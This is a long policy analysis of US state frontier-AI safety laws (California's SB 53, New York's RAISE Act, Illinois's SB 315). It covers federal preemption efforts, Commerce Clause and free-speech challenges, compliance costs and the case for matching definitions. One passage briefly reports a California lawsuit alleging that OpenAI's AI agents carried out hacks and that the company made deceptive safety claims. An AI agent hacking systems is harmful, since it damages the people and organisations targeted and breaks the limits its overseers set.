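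A state might repeal its definition to keep its share of broadband funding, even though the funding condition would not invalidate the definition. Up to $21 billion of the $42 billion broadband programme remains for uses such as mapping and making internet access affordable. The order also tells agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

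A state that lost broadband money could sue. Agencies generally cannot attach conditions to grants without authority from Congress, and the 2021 law that created the broadband programme has no condition about AI. The moratorium that senators rejected in 2025 would have attached one, so a state could argue that Congress had considered such a condition and refused it.

### The lawsuits so far

The task force's first success came in Colorado. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had repealed the law by July, but the administration was still citing it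 in a new proposal against state AI rules.

In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Neither law contained a compute threshold or a definition of catastrophic risk, so these cases offer little guidance on how a court would treat either.

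As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to overturn SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. In February, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked the Commerce Department to include RAISE in the review, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported.

The companies with the clearest right to sue may see little to gain, because the three laws mostly require disclosures that leading developers already make. Anthropic even endorsed SB 53. The Justice Department could sue on its own, but according to WLF's commentary, it would have a harder time than it did in Colorado, where xAI had already sued.

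A ruling could instead come from an enforcement action, because a company sued by a state can argue in its defence that the law is invalid. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). New York's attorney general created a unit in November to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026), and RAISE takes effect soon after.

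States also have laws that do not depend on definitions of catastrophic risk. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over hacks by its agents, alleging that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and had obstructed the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Because allegations of deception and public nuisance require no compute threshold or minimum number of casualties, they could go ahead even if a court struck down every definition in SB 53.

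### The dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

The main constitutional argument against a divergent definition relies on the "dormant Commerce Clause". The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

A state law that favours local businesses over those from other states is almost always invalid. To defend such a law, the state must show that it has a legitimate purpose, such as protecting health, and no non-discriminatory way to achieve it.

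Courts usually apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. The challenger must show that the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state. The company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant, though it already had one just across the border in California. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

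Opponents of state regulation also used to argue that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court largely rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in states such as Iowa would have to change their barns or give up the California market.

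All nine justices agreed that such effects outside the state are not enough to invalidate a law, but they divided over balancing the law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits. Four thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Five thought they had, but one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concluded that judges cannot weigh economic costs against the welfare of pigs, so the producers lost five to four. Six justices remained willing to balance costs against non-economic benefits in other cases.

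In an article on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, Denning (2023) concludes that the decision ended the argument from out-of-state effects but not the wider doctrine. Some of the argument may still survive in the lower courts. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic-drug prices because the law controlled sales that took place entirely outside the state.

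### A Texas model under a Washington threshold

Suppose Washington State copies SB 53 but sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations. A Texas company with $800 million in annual revenue trains a model in Texas with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it nationwide. No other state's law covers the model, so the company sues Washington.

A court would probably find that the threshold does not discriminate against out-of-state developers, because it would apply equally to a company in Seattle. It would not matter much if every covered developer were based in another state. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations in Maryland, although all the producers were from other states. The result would be different if Washington State exempted models trained in data centres within its borders.

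The company would then object that Washington was regulating work done in Texas. This objection is weak under *Ross* if the company has customers in Washington. A compute threshold is less intrusive than the California pork law upheld in *Ross*, which set animal housing standards for farmers in other states. The threshold only determines which companies must publish a framework and report incidents, not how they train their models.

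The company's remaining argument would rest on the balancing test. It could compare its model to the pigs in *Ross*. A farmer cannot easily raise one part of a pig to California's standard and the rest to Iowa's, and a developer trains a model once for customers everywhere, so a framework written for Washington would affect how the company secured and tested the model for all its users. But the company would have to show harm to interstate commerce beyond its own expenses, and a duty to write and follow a safety plan would seldom stop it from selling the model anywhere.

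Washington would need to show some benefit from covering models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Using the EU's threshold would help, because the state could cite the EU's presumption that such models have high-impact capabilities. Washington would need more support for a threshold that no other government used. It would probably win with either threshold, because it claims to be preventing mass casualties, and courts rarely strike down non-discriminatory safety laws under *Pike*.

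If the company had no customers, staff or computers in Washington, it would have a much better case. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork law from an Illinois law on company takeovers, which it had struck down in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). The Illinois law could apply to share sales between people with no connection to Illinois.

### New York's territorial limit

RAISE avoids most of this problem because, unlike SB 53, it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore considers RAISE more likely to survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. The table applies both laws to developers that have each trained a model in Texas using more than 10^26 operations.

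| Developer | RAISE | SB 53, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access in every state | Covered | Covered |
| Blocks users in New York and California | Not covered | Covered |
| Blocks those users, but has engineers in Manhattan working on the model | Covered | Covered |
| Uses the model only in its Texas offices | Not covered | Covered |

A company that uses its model only in Texas would have the strongest constitutional objection to SB 53. A California court could avoid the constitutional question by reading a geographic limit into the statute. Under *Sullivan v. Oracle* (Cal. 2011), courts there presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it made that intention clear. The resulting limit would probably be close to New York's rule, but it would take a lawsuit to establish it.

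Even if a court ruled against SB 53 in such a case, the effect would be small. Both laws have severability clauses, which preserve the rest of a statute if a court invalidates part of it. A ruling that SB 53 could not apply to a company with no tie to California would leave the law in force for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco.

RAISE's limit also lets a developer with no operations in New York avoid the law by blocking users there. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. Companies offering a finished model can usually tell, so New York could reply that developers who object to its rules need not serve its residents.

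New York's exemption for its own accredited colleges is a greater weakness. If a university in Massachusetts trained a frontier model for research and let New Yorkers use it, the university could argue that the law discriminated against it. No university is known to have trained a model that large, and a court could fix the problem by extending the exemption to colleges elsewhere. Another state could copy RAISE's territorial limit without copying this preference.

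### Whether conflicting definitions are weaker in court

The best precedent for uniform definitions is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on lorries. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver could not legally cross from one state to the other without changing them.

A developer can comply with different AI thresholds in different states, so they do not create that kind of conflict. If one state sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and another at 10^26, the developer can follow the stricter rule everywhere or file reports only where it must. The Court in *Ross* also treated *Bibb* as part of a line of cases about trains, trucks and other transport, and might not extend it to software.

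Differing definitions of harm could come closer to creating a conflict between state laws, because those laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose another state lowered the casualty figure from California's 50 to 10. A developer whose model could plausibly contribute to 30 deaths might truthfully tell Californians that the model posed no catastrophic risk, but the same statement would be false in the other state. The developer could avoid this by stating which definition it was using.

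Matching definitions would not affect a discrimination claim or help defend a law that reached companies with no connection to the state. They could help when a court weighs a law's burdens against its benefits, because a fourth state that copied California's text would add less to a developer's burden than one that wrote its own. But the three states' different deadlines, audits and filing duties also count towards that burden.

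Critics of state regulation see the doctrine as a greater threat to state laws. a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that several state proposals are constitutionally vulnerable. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* contends that AI development involves interstate commerce far more than older technologies did, which would make *Ross* a poor guide. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, which uses RAISE as an example of a law on AI training, finds it ironic that courts might strike down state laws that Congress had declined to preempt.

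Other critics concede that existing doctrine gives them little help. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) describes *Ross* as part of a judicial retreat that leaves such disputes to Congress and the executive. The Cato Institute (2026) proposes a separate "obstruction doctrine", under which courts would ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. The proposal draws on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a bus operator run a route to Oregon because existing services were adequate. A requirement to publish a safety plan above a compute threshold does not keep anyone out of a market, so it would probably pass this test too.

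These concessions are more persuasive than the warnings because they come from groups that would like the courts to do more. A state worried about a lawsuit would gain more from adding New York's territorial limit than from changing its threshold to match another state's. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by setting a minimum federal standard and expressly authorising stricter state laws, because the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict state laws that Congress has clearly permitted.

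### Definitions that compel opinions

Definitions matter to free-speech challenges when a law makes a company take a position on a disputed question. The government can more freely require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product than opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social-media companies report whether and how they defined terms such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably compelled the companies to express views on controversial subjects.

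California's definition of catastrophic risk is easier to defend, since it refers to deaths, property damage and a short list of behaviours. A framework still requires predictions, and a developer could argue that a forecast of how its model might help a terrorist is an opinion. The EU's definition would carry more legal risk in the United States. If a state required developers to assess "harmful manipulation" or effects on "society as a whole", its law would look much more like the one in *X Corp.*

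A law with unclear terms can also be challenged as too vague to follow. xAI has made both arguments against AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. The state replied that the law requires only factual and commercial information and gives sufficient guidance, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, notes that the case has since gone to appeal.

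A developer could also argue that the undefined term "single incident" is too vague. Copying the term from another state's law would not make it clearer, but a state could define it, for example by counting attacks by the same model within 72 hours as one incident.

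## What divergence costs

Even if a court upholds a state's unusual definition, developers have to pay to comply with it. A single national law would remove only part of what companies spend on state AI laws, though critics of state regulation often count all of that spending as the cost of a "patchwork".

The cost of divergence is only what a developer spends on handling differences between the state laws. Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on writing its safety framework, assessing its models and preparing for incidents. If Congress replaced the three state laws with one law that imposed the same duties, the developer would still spend the $3 million, so that is the cost of regulation. The developer might also pay lawyers in three states and send the same summaries to three agencies. It would have to do this even if the three laws were identical, because it answers to three governments.

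A fourth state can limit the cost of divergence by copying the existing text, but its law will still add to the number of governments involved, which only Congress can reduce.

### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Example | Would matching definitions remove it? | Would a single national law remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out whether a law applies | Checking revenue for one state and AI spending for another | Yes | Yes |
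| Duplicate filings | Sending the same risk summary to three agencies | No | Yes |
| Conflicting duties | A statement about catastrophic risk that is true under one state's definition and false under another's | Mostly | Yes |
| Legal uncertainty | Courts in three states interpreting "single incident" | Partly | Partly |
| Several enforcers | Three attorneys general suing over one failure | No | Only if one body enforces it |

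A developer can now work out whether it is covered in all three states by adding up its training compute and checking last year's revenue. If one state switched to the FRONTIER Act's size test, the developer would also have to add up three years of AI spending every month. This would make little difference to a company with $50 billion in revenue, which is far above every threshold. The burden would fall mainly on companies near a threshold, including some that would pay for legal advice and learn that they had no duties.

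A developer can publish one framework and one transparency report on its website for all three states, but it must send its summaries of risks from internal use to each state separately. These are due every three months by default, so from 2027 a large developer will send up to 12 summaries a year, eight of them near-copies. Each copy should take little more time than checking an agency's form and uploading the file.

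None of the three laws appears to require anything that another forbids, so conflicting duties impose almost no burden today. The burden of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. Identical wording reduces that uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it, because courts in different states can still read the same phrase differently.

Multiple enforcers can multiply penalties. The table shows the maximum penalties if a large developer fails to report an incident to any of the three states, then fails to report a second incident to any of them a year later. These figures are based on each failure counting as one violation in each state.

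| | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Second failure | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $7 million |

The two failures could cost up to $10 million, compared with up to $2 million under a single law with California's penalties. Three copies of California's law would allow $6 million, so half of the $8 million gap comes from having three enforcers. The other half comes from the higher penalties for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The actual penalty in each state depends on how severe the violation is.

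Some complaints about penalties concern regulation itself. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three business groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. None of the three laws gives developers a grace period. A uniform national law could impose the same fine and also lack a grace period.

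### Disclosure statements, fees and whistleblowers

The three states already share their definitions, so the differences that developers now pay for are almost all in duties, deadlines and penalties.

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate text requires the statement to include the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its major owners. A publicly traded company names only owners with at least 50%, so many will have nobody to name. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the past five years.

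The statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it early if any of the information changes materially. A private start-up could therefore have to file after each funding round that gives an investor a 5% stake. Illinois copied the programme but requires renewal every year. Both states can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, so a filing 90 days late could cost $90,000.

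The fees that fund the regulators could cost more than the paperwork. Large developers in both states must pay "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering the law, but neither statute specifies whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue, and neither caps the total. According to MultiState, New York's fee appeared only in the final version of the bill and has no equivalent in California, where taxpayers fund the work.

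New York's frontier-AI law has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. California and Illinois require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates and share reports with directors every quarter. A company can use one channel for both states and could open it to its New York staff at little extra cost.

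Notices to staff need slightly more care because the two states' whistleblower protections differ. The Illinois legislation protects employees who take their concerns to the state's emergency management agency. SB 53's list of protected recipients includes the attorney general and federal authorities but not California's Office of Emergency Services.

Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer can use that version everywhere, so the extra cost should be small.

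### Illinois's yearly audit

The independent audit is probably the most expensive difference among the three laws. A company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Under the act as published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with section 10, which contains the duties to follow a framework, publish transparency reports, summarise internal risks and avoid false statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the audit does not directly cover it, though a framework must describe how the company responds to incidents. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also refers to compliance with the whole act. A developer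 that ordered an audit on that basis would pay for more than the law requires.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have or hire people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to work on its premises and can limit note-taking.

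The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how it could improve. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

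State officials may never see the whole report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some anyway.

In its May 2026 *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315*, the trade group NetChoice called the bill's audit requirement "an impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier safety audits. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is modest because it only verifies whether a developer follows its own framework.

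The reply is mostly right. If a framework promises to test every model for help with making pathogens before release, an auditor can check the dates and records of those tests without deciding whether the tests were good enough. Auditors in other industries do this kind of work routinely. NetChoice's objection still matters for the price of an audit, because the first auditors will have to develop their methods and charge for the time. A developer can also make its audit cheaper by promising less.

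The Illinois audit appears to have no published price. It covers only compliance, so it should cost less than the more thorough kind Brundage and colleagues advocate, in which outsiders also evaluate a developer's systems and check its safety and security claims. At a hypothetical price of $600,000, the Illinois audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.12% of that revenue.

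For most developers this would be new spending. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to outside review, giving OpenAI 50% and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each. OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework.

The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, so a company facing a $2 million bill could save money by breaking the law once. The $3 million maximum for later violations and the bad publicity make companies unlikely to try this.

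The Illinois audit is better understood as a cost of one state's choice to regulate more strictly than as a cost of divergence. If California and New York adopted the same audit, the laws would match but developers would still pay for it. They would save the money if Illinois repealed the requirement, which would also make the laws match. The audit would become a cost of divergence if a second state required a different one and would not accept Illinois's.

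### What the published figures measure

No published study appears to isolate what differing definitions of frontier models or catastrophic risk cost developers. The figures cited in this debate mostly measure government budgets, the cost of a single law, or the cost of laws that cover far more companies.

California's SB 53 might cost the Office of Emergency Services low millions of dollars a year and the Department of Technology possibly hundreds of thousands, according to a committee analysis of the September 2025 text. The Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that under the July version, which still included audits, the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants.

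These budgets give a rough idea of the fees in New York and Illinois. If a state's office cost $2 million a year and six developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $333,000 a year. The fee would be the same whether or not the state's definitions matched anyone else's.

The most detailed estimate of what developers themselves would pay is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers the cost of an early draft of the EU AI Act to the developer of a general-purpose model. The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, assumed five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, two rounds of outside evaluation in case the model failed the first, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The compliance costs below are the sums of these items.

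| Training operations | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying the chips, which a company can reuse for later models. Renting enough computing for 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, and €1.4 million is roughly 1% of that.

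The compliance figures in euros are more useful than the percentages, but they also have limits. The EU replaced the draft before passing the Act, and the estimate covers one law with one set of definitions, so it measures the cost of regulation rather than the cost of divergence. Still, it suggests that complying with a fairly demanding law costs a frontier developer one or two million euros per model, not hundreds of millions.

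Other European figures are for ordinary AI systems and do not transfer to frontier models. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether language models can assess compliance, repeats estimates that one assessment under the EU's rules can cost €7,500 and account for up to 17% of a project's total expense. For a $139 million training run, 17% would be about $24 million, some 3,000 times the €7,500 estimate.

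Those disputed early European estimates depended heavily on how the law defined high-risk AI and on whether to count things that companies already did. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller explains that his figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff left that cost out because most of the companies already had such systems. Mueller adds that the debate rested on what fraction of AI systems the law would classify as high-risk.

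When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, most of a leading developer's base compliance cost is not new, and the extra filings, fees and legal advice account for a much larger share of the cost that state laws add.

The largest American cost estimates come from industry-funded groups. ITIF, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, estimated in 2022 that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, those laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Privacy laws can apply to any sizeable business with customer data, from hospitals to online shops, while the frontier-AI laws fully cover perhaps five to eight companies.

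The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has published an article claiming a "$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend" from preempting state laws. Divided among eight frontier developers, that would be $75 billion each, so nearly all of any such benefit would have to come from preempting other AI laws, such as those on hiring, housing or consumer products. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of differing compute thresholds.

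CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned that differences between SB 53 and the original RAISE Act could leave companies with "a medley of compliance burdens", but it did not estimate their cost. New York has since removed many of those differences. For example, the state cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

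### An illustrative sum

Without a study of differing definitions, a simple calculation can at least show which quantities matter. Suppose that a developer's yearly cost is

base cost + (number of states × extra cost per state).

The base cost is $3 million, roughly what The Future Society's estimate implies for a company that releases two very large models a year. Each state adds $200,000 for filings and local lawyers if all the states use identical definitions. If every state's definitions differ, each state adds $600,000, because the developer also has to work out its status and adjust its risk assessments for each one. Both extra costs are guesses. The percentages are shares of $500 million in revenue, the level at which a developer counts as large.

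| | Identical definitions | Differing definitions | Cost of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | $3.6 million (0.72%) | $4.8 million (0.96%) | $1.2 million (0.24%) |
| 20 states | $7 million (1.4%) | $15 million (3%) | $8 million (1.6%) |

With three states, the base cost makes up most of the total even if every definition differs, but with 20 states, divergence alone costs more than twice as much as the base. If the extra cost per state under differing definitions were $1 million instead of $600,000, divergence would cost $2.4 million for three states and $16 million for 20.

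Twenty states would be unlikely to write 20 different sets of definitions, though. Suppose they used only three sets between them, and each set cost the developer $400,000 a year to deal with. The total would then be

$3 million + (20 × $200,000) + (3 × $400,000) = $8.2 million.

This is much closer to the $7 million under identical definitions than to the $15 million under 20 different sets. A state that cannot match everyone can still save developers most of the extra cost by copying an existing set.

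The calculation leaves out audits and regulators' fees, which could matter as much as definitions. If all 20 states charged a fee of $333,000, the developer would owe another $6.7 million. If each state also required its own $600,000 audit, the developer would pay $12 million more, compared with $600,000 for a single audit that all 20 accepted. In this example, the developer would save more if states accepted one another's audits than if they agreed on definitions.

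The same $15 million cost would affect other companies very differently. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be 0.03% of revenue. If the states removed their revenue test, the open-weight laboratory with $15 million in revenue would face a cost equal to a full year's revenue, but only about 2% of its yearly spending on AI. Training budgets are also large by comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a training programme in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

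### Following the strictest rule everywhere

A developer can avoid some of these costs by running one compliance programme that meets the strictest rule on each point. Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider combining their programmes for the three states. Illinois's law makes this fairly easy because, according to DLA Piper, the state's legislators generally chose the more robust version where California and New York differed.

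In the illustrative sum, suppose that a single strict programme raises the base cost from $3 million to $5 million but removes the extra $400,000 per state for differing definitions. The programme would save money only with more than five states. With three, the developer would spend $5.6 million, compared with $4.8 million if it treated each state separately. With 20, it would spend $9 million instead of $15 million.

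A company that follows the stricter threshold from each state's law may end up meeting a standard that no legislature chose. Suppose one state sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations and its casualty threshold at 50 people, and another sets them at 10^26 operations and 10 people. A company that used the lower number in each case would assess a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations for accidents that might kill 30 people, which neither state requires. The extra assessment might make the model safer, but the company would be paying for it because the two laws differ.

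A developer that goes beyond the legal minimum can also be fined for breaking its own framework. If a developer includes Illinois-style audits in the framework it publishes for every state and then misses an audit, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, even though California does not require audits.

A single programme would not reduce the number of filings, fees or enforcers, and it would spread one state's choices across the country. An Illinois audit costs about the same however many customers a company has, so companies would probably pay for it out of profits at first and might later recover some of the cost through higher prices. If a company with 50 million subscribers passed on the whole cost of a $600,000 audit, each subscriber would pay just over one cent a year.

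Subscribers in Texas would pay that cent without having voted for Illinois's legislators. They could also read the published audit report, and any improvement in the company's safety practices would protect them as much as it would protect people in Chicago.

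## The argument for matching definitions, premise by premise

When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she described it as "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The argument for such a benchmark has four premises:

- There is an outside standard that a state can match.
- A model is as dangerous in one state as in another, so one definition should serve everywhere.
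- Different definitions burden developers without making anyone safer.
- A state can match definitions without weakening its law.

If all four premises are true, a state has good reason to copy its definitions and little reason to write its own. This conclusion is only about definitions. A legislator could accept it and still want tougher penalties than California's, and it does not imply that Congress should forbid stricter state laws. Bommasani and colleagues take a similarly limited view, writing that states can "pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions".

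### Which standard is there to match?

Congress has not defined catastrophic risk from AI, and the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a state cannot match everybody. Supporters of harmonisation can reply that the states have produced their own standard. Before Governor Hochul signed New York's bill, Julie Samuels, head of the New York trade group Tech:NYC, said that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "then we've just created a national standard", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

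The reply works, but it turns the argument into a reason for a state to copy California, not to follow federal or international rules. California's text also became the standard largely because of timing. When New York's legislature passed the first RAISE Act in June 2025, California's SB 53 was still a bill, and no state had a law for New York to match.

Lehane (2025), writing to Governor Newsom on behalf of OpenAI, proposed in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that California treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that national bodies can do tests that a state cannot, including tests that require sensitive information and national-security expertise.

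That is a good reason to leave some testing to national bodies, but the proposal went much further. If a company signed the Code and then failed to report a fatal incident, European officials might act, but California would have already accepted the signature as compliance. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter critique by nomadsvagabonds, calls this substitution rather than harmonisation, because the state would lose its power to enforce its own rules independently. California instead chose the narrower deemed-compliance clause, which covers only incident reporting and only federal standards.

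A state could still copy the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers that sell models above that threshold in Europe already have to assess them, so the state law would add little to their work. The new work would fall mostly on developers that stay out of Europe, and the state's threshold would differ from those in all other American frontier-AI laws.

### The same model, different tolerance for risk

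A model has the same weights in Albany as in Austin, so if it can guide someone through making a nerve agent in one city, it can do so in the other. The compute threshold is meant to identify models with such abilities, and how well it does so is a factual question. Two states that impose the same duties therefore have little reason to set different thresholds unless one has better evidence.

The casualty threshold is partly a value judgement, because two legislatures that agree on every fact about a model could still set different thresholds. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an accident that kills 30 people. Making the developer plan for such accidents would cost $200,000 a year and halve the chance, preventing 0.015 deaths a year on average. A legislature that valued preventing a death at $10 million would put the benefit at $150,000 a year and keep the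 threshold at 50. One that used $20 million would put the benefit at $300,000 and lower the threshold.

States also differ in how much damage they can absorb. A loss of $1 billion is about 2% of Wyoming's yearly economic output but only about 0.02% of California's.

Supporters of a single definition could answer that no state should make this choice alone. Most of the 30 victims would probably live in other states, as would most of the customers and shareholders who paid the $200,000. A legislature that considered only its own residents would undercount both the benefits and the costs.

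This is a good argument for a decision by Congress, where every state is represented, but a weaker one for copying California. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warns that California's regulations "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". Voluntary copying would have much the same effect, although each state could later amend its copy.

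### Differences that add protection

Some differences between definitions create work for developers with almost no benefit. If a fourth state wrote "50 or more people" instead of "more than 50", developers would have to check another definition, and the state's law would cover only one additional case, accidents with exactly 50 casualties.

The first RAISE Act differed from California's law in a more useful way. It required developers to report a theft of model weights if the theft gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if it injured nobody. Billy Richling, a spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we intended to close a loophole". Reporting a theft takes a company little work, and an early report could help officials act before anyone uses the stolen model.

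The original bill's size test was spending more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so it also covered well-funded start-ups with few sales. The final law uses a revenue test, which leaves those start-ups out.

Some supporters overstated what that bill would have done. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quotes a source who complained, after Hochul proposed replacing the bill, that "they just let China off the hook". The source meant the provision on distilled models, which was aimed at companies such as DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million to train. But under the New York State Senate text, the bill's duties applied only to developers whose total computing costs for training passed $100 million, and a distilled model counted toward that total only if its computing cost more than $5 million. A company making $6 million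 models would therefore have had to train 17 of them before the duties applied.

Supporters of harmonisation might agree that stolen weights should be reportable but want all the states to make the change together. That would be ideal, but one state usually has to go first. OpenAI has accepted this when the change is a new duty rather than a new definition. In an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, the company praised Illinois for adding yearly audits to the regulatory approach the state shares with California and New York, and called the result "reverse federalism in action".

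Some complaints about differences between state laws are really complaints about regulation. CCIA warned that California and New York would impose conflicting burdens, but it also objected that both measures focused on large developers and overlooked risky models from small ones. Making the two laws identical would not have answered that objection.

A legislature considering its own wording should be able to name an event or company that California's definition misses, and explain what officials would do with the extra information. The provision on stolen weights passes this test, and changing "more than 50" to "50 or more" does not.

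### What New York lost and gained

New York is the best test of whether a state can match definitions without weakening its law. On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent legislators a proposal to replace their entire bill with text taken nearly verbatim from SB 53. The sponsors, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had wanted a stronger law than California's. According to Route Fifty, legislators saw the proposal as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and expected a veto if they refused. They won some changes before she signed the bill ten days later.

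| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Size test for the main duties | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
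| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights without injury | Reportable if it showed increased risk | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |

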